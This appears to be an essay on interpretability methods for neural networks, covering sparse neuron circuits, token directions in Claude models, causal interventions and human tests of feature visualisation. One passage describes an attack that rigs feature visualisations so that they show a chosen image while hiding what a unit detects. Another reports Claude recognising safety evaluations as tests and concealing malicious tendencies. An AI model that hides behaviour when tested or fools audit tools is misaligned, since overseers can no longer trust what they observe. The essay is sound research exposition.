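Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject, so that "The parents" leads to "are" and not "is". They measured m, the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. They then kept a small set of neurons working and fixed all the others at their average activation, an intervention called mean ablation. The result is

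faithfulness = (m with only the set working − m with none working) / (m of the full model − m with none working)

If m is 4 for the full model and 0 with no neurons working, a set of neurons that gives 3.8 has a faithfulness of 0.95. The reverse test held the chosen set fixed and left the rest working. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect results on both tests. Sets built from the features of sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features) were no smaller. Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction errors that interrupt attribution graphs.

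A small set of neurons isn't necessarily easy to interpret, though. These 200 neurons could control the verb even if each also responds to many other things in other texts, and the test sentences came from four simple templates. The questions about cities and state capitals provide better evidence of meaning. Arora and colleagues found small groups of neurons for single steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's output by altering them. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also cites recent work by Tigges and others on a Qwen model, in which short descriptions of neurons predicted their strong activations. Learned features aren't always a better choice than neurons. Results from the benchmark *MIB* (2025) cast doubt on the value of sparse autoencoders for locating variables that researchers already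 know a model uses.

Another option is to train a network that suits the diagram. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models in which training forces most weights to zero. Their neurons often match simple concepts, such as how deeply one list is nested inside another, and their circuits for particular tasks are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that perform the tasks equally well. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), many of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. This is the most favourable case yet for a node-link view, because there are few lines to draw and the nodes are meaningful. But the diagram explains a specially trained model, and most people want to understand the models already in use.

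*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* studies Anthropic's Claude models using directions tied to tokens, rather than neurons or learned features. For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers calculate the direction in a layer's vector that makes the model more likely to output that token, now or later, on average over 1,000 prompts. They then read which tokens are strongest at each point in the calculation. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions gave the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

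The study also shows why size is a poor guide to importance. The researchers split the model's representation of a concept into the part that a few of these token directions could reproduce and the rest. The first part, which belongs to what they call the J-space, held only 6–7% of the variance. They asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, and tried to change its choice by swapping one part or the other. The new item reached the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials when they swapped the small part and in 5% when they swapped the large one. They gave both swaps the same strength, so the result measures how effective each part is for its size, not how much each contributed in the unaltered run. Still, a diagram that scaled its lines by size would draw most attention to the part that had less effect on the answer when swapped.

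### A bright path need not be a cause

A representation can also be strong and accurate without affecting the task. In another experiment from the same study, Claude read short passages in Spanish and other languages, then did one of four tasks. The name of the language was about equally prominent inside the model in all four. The researchers then replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. When asked, the model now identified the passage's language as French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish, and it still noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. A viewer who saw "Spanish" highlighted and assumed the model was using it would have been right in two of the tasks and wrong in the other two.

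A display can also leave out information the model uses. When the model had to continue a text with lines of a certain length, it broke its lines in about the right place, yet the display showed no numbers. The model must have tracked the length in some form the display couldn't show.

To find out whether a path matters, a researcher has to intervene. Removing it tests whether the model needs it, and replacing its signal with another tests whether the answer changes as predicted. A removal can mislead if the network has a backup path. Suppose neuron A normally has an activation of 2, and neuron B starts working only when A is weak:

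B = ReLU(2 − A)

output = A + B

| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove A | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A and hold B at its original value | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If component A supplies the whole output in the normal run but component B takes over when A is removed, removing A doesn't change the output. Removing A while holding B at its normal value of zero eliminates the output, which shows A's direct effect. The first test shows that the network would still work without A, and the second shows that A produced the output in the normal run. A drawing of that run's activations would include A but not B, because B is zero unless A is removed.

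McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in language models in *The Hydra Effect*. When they removed one attention layer, another made up for some of the loss. They were surprised to see it even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so might teach it to cope with damage.

Holding other parts fixed can also show which path an effect takes. In the Claude study, swapping only the part of a concept outside the J-space changed the answer to a two-step question in 28% of trials. When the researchers also held the J-space part at its original value, the rate fell to 6%. Most of the effect had therefore passed through the J-space.

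Even without any intervention, a thick band leaving one layer in a diagram may represent a signal that the next layer partly erases. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares what successive layers add to a model's vectors. In five of the seven model families studied, each layer tended to undo part of what the previous one had written. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions averaged about −0.2, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. If both contributions are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. The correction also grows with the strength of the earlier contribution, which may help explain why researchers often have to exaggerate a feature greatly before a model's behaviour changes.

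### Predicting what a neuron responds to

Researchers can test whether a picture of a neuron helps people predict the neuron's response, instead of asking them whether the picture is helpful. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test for feature maps in Inception-V1. Participants saw one photograph that activated a feature map strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and had to choose the strong one. As a guide, they also saw nine reference images for strong activation and nine for weak. These were either real photographs or synthetic pictures made by feature visualisation, the method in DeepVisionVR that adjusts an image until it strongly activates a feature map.

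The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly 92% of the time with real photographs and 82% with synthetic pictures. Without reference images, they were close to the 50% expected by chance. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between those who knew about convolutional networks and those who didn't. Expertise evidently doesn't make these pictures much easier to read, which matters for tools aimed at experts. Photographs would be better for labeling the nodes in a scene, and they are also simpler to produce.

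Borowski and colleagues deliberately made the task easy by using the most extreme photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task with 767 units (mostly feature maps) from nine models and more than 1,900 people online. With real photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every model. Neither larger models nor more training data helped, and no model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), the oldest of the nine.

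A slightly harder version of the task, run on two of the models, took the strong photograph from the 99th percentile instead of the very top of the range. The photograph still activated the unit more than nearly all other images did, but accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures it was close to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most, but not how it responds to more ordinary images. These experiments also tested one unit at a time, and predicting a single unit's response is much easier than predicting the network's answer.

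Some of the 80% may not reflect understanding at all. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the range, which say almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a model called ResNet-50 and 53.6% for one called ViT-B/32. They could still use the weak references to rule out one of the photographs. A fairer measure is the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026):

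explanation utility = P(correct with the explanation) − P(correct without it)

With the uninformative images as the baseline, ResNet-50's 83% in the earlier study is a gain of 23 points. Colin and colleagues calculate a gain of 27 points for ViT-B/32, which had scored lower at 80%, so ViT-B/32 ranks above ResNet-50 on this measure.

Their own experiments used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. Participants saw what activates a feature, then either clicked on the part of a new image where they expected it to be active or described it in words, rather than choosing between two images. After quality checks, there were 377 participants for six models. On a scale where chance is 50, the median score for clicking was between 71 and 86. People can therefore predict where many features will be active, though they scored lower on newer general-purpose models than on an older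 type of the same size.

Colin and colleagues write that models can seem more interpretable than they are. Participants who wrote descriptions rated their confidence highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest score for clicking and the least agreement between different people's descriptions.

Better pictures can help somewhat. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test in which 174 people saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different part hidden, and guessed which one a unit would favour. The method used to make the reference pictures significantly affected the participants' accuracy.

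### A picture of something else

Feature visualisation has a more basic weakness, which is that a network can respond to synthetic images quite differently from photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, exploited this to make a unit display whatever they wanted. Let F be a unit that responds to feathers and D one that responds to donuts. They trained a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, their circuit amounts to

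B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

E is 1 for a photograph, so B is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualisation shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues put such a circuit behind every output of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a variation, they made the visualisations show the *Mona Lisa*.

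An attacker needs access to the model to do this, so it is mainly a concern when an outside auditor relies on pictures of a model that somebody else supplied. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered Inception-V1. They compared the activations produced by the synthetic picture for an output class, such as a type of cat, with those produced by real photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those from photographs of unrelated classes. They became more similar only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues tested only the pictures for the final layer, so pictures for earlier layers might do better.

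They also proved a theorem that fits the results with people. Feature visualisation finds the input that activates a unit most, but we can infer very little about a function's other values from where it reaches its maximum. For any such picture of an unknown neural network, another network could produce the same picture and yet respond very differently to other images. The theorem rules out a guarantee, for networks in general, that these pictures show how a unit responds to other images. Particular pictures may still help people predict those responses, and Borowski's participants did predict well above chance. But the drop at the 99th percentile is what we would expect if people knew the maximum and had to guess the rest.

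### What a picture can do without proof

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation, but for exploration rather than confirmation, and always together with other methods. The best defence of node-link views is also that they give researchers ideas to test. A mistaken idea does little harm if a proper test follows. Summit's diagram for the tench, for example, gave developers a good reason to check the training photographs.

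In the Claude study, researchers explored the model with an interactive grid of words arranged by layer and position. In some safety evaluations they saw words such as "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. This gave them a hypothesis to test. The evidence came from suppressing these representations, after which the model could show malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

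Some faults hardly need an intervention to detect. If a layer outputs zero for every test image, it passes no information about them to the next layer, and the drawing is enough to show that something is wrong. A node-link diagram could also help expose the attack on feature visualisation, because the extra classifier needs links to every unit it controls. A viewer who knew the intended architecture might notice those links, but would see no sign of the attack in the pictures of feathers and donuts alone.

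It is still unclear how often this works in practice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes measuring how much more often people fix a model's errors with an explanation than without one.

### What a view must add to support a causal claim

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* that researchers must test their interpretations of visual features with controlled interventions. Their framework lets people find a feature and change it. A node-link tool needs a similar function, which should work on links as well as nodes. Switching off a neuron changes everything it feeds, so that test can't show whether one particular link matters.

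To test the link from neuron i to neuron j, a program can replace the signal on that link with its average and leave the neuron's other links alone. If z_j is the weighted sum entering neuron j, and ā_i is the average activation of neuron i over many inputs, then

new z_j = z_j − w_ij (a_i − ā_i)

If a connection has a weight of 0.8 and its source neuron has an activation of 2 and an average activation of 0.5, replacing the activation with the average lowers the sum by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The program then runs the rest of the original network and reports the change in its final answer. The average is usually a better replacement than zero, because the neuron may never output zero in normal use.

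The user should have to predict the new answer before seeing it, since almost any result can seem reasonable afterwards. The program should also make the same kind of change to randomly chosen links with similar contributions. If those changes alter the answer just as much, the network is sensitive to this kind of change in general, and the link isn't special. The program can look for backup paths by repeating the test while holding the later neurons outside the proposed path at their original values. A link that matters only in this second test did contribute to the answer, but the network can produce the same answer without it.

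If the user also claims to know what the neuron represents, that label needs its own test on ordinary inputs, including ones that activate the neuron only moderately. A successful test on one photograph supports a claim about that photograph alone. To support a claim about the model's general behaviour, the program would have to repeat the test on inputs the user didn't choose and show how often the prediction was right.
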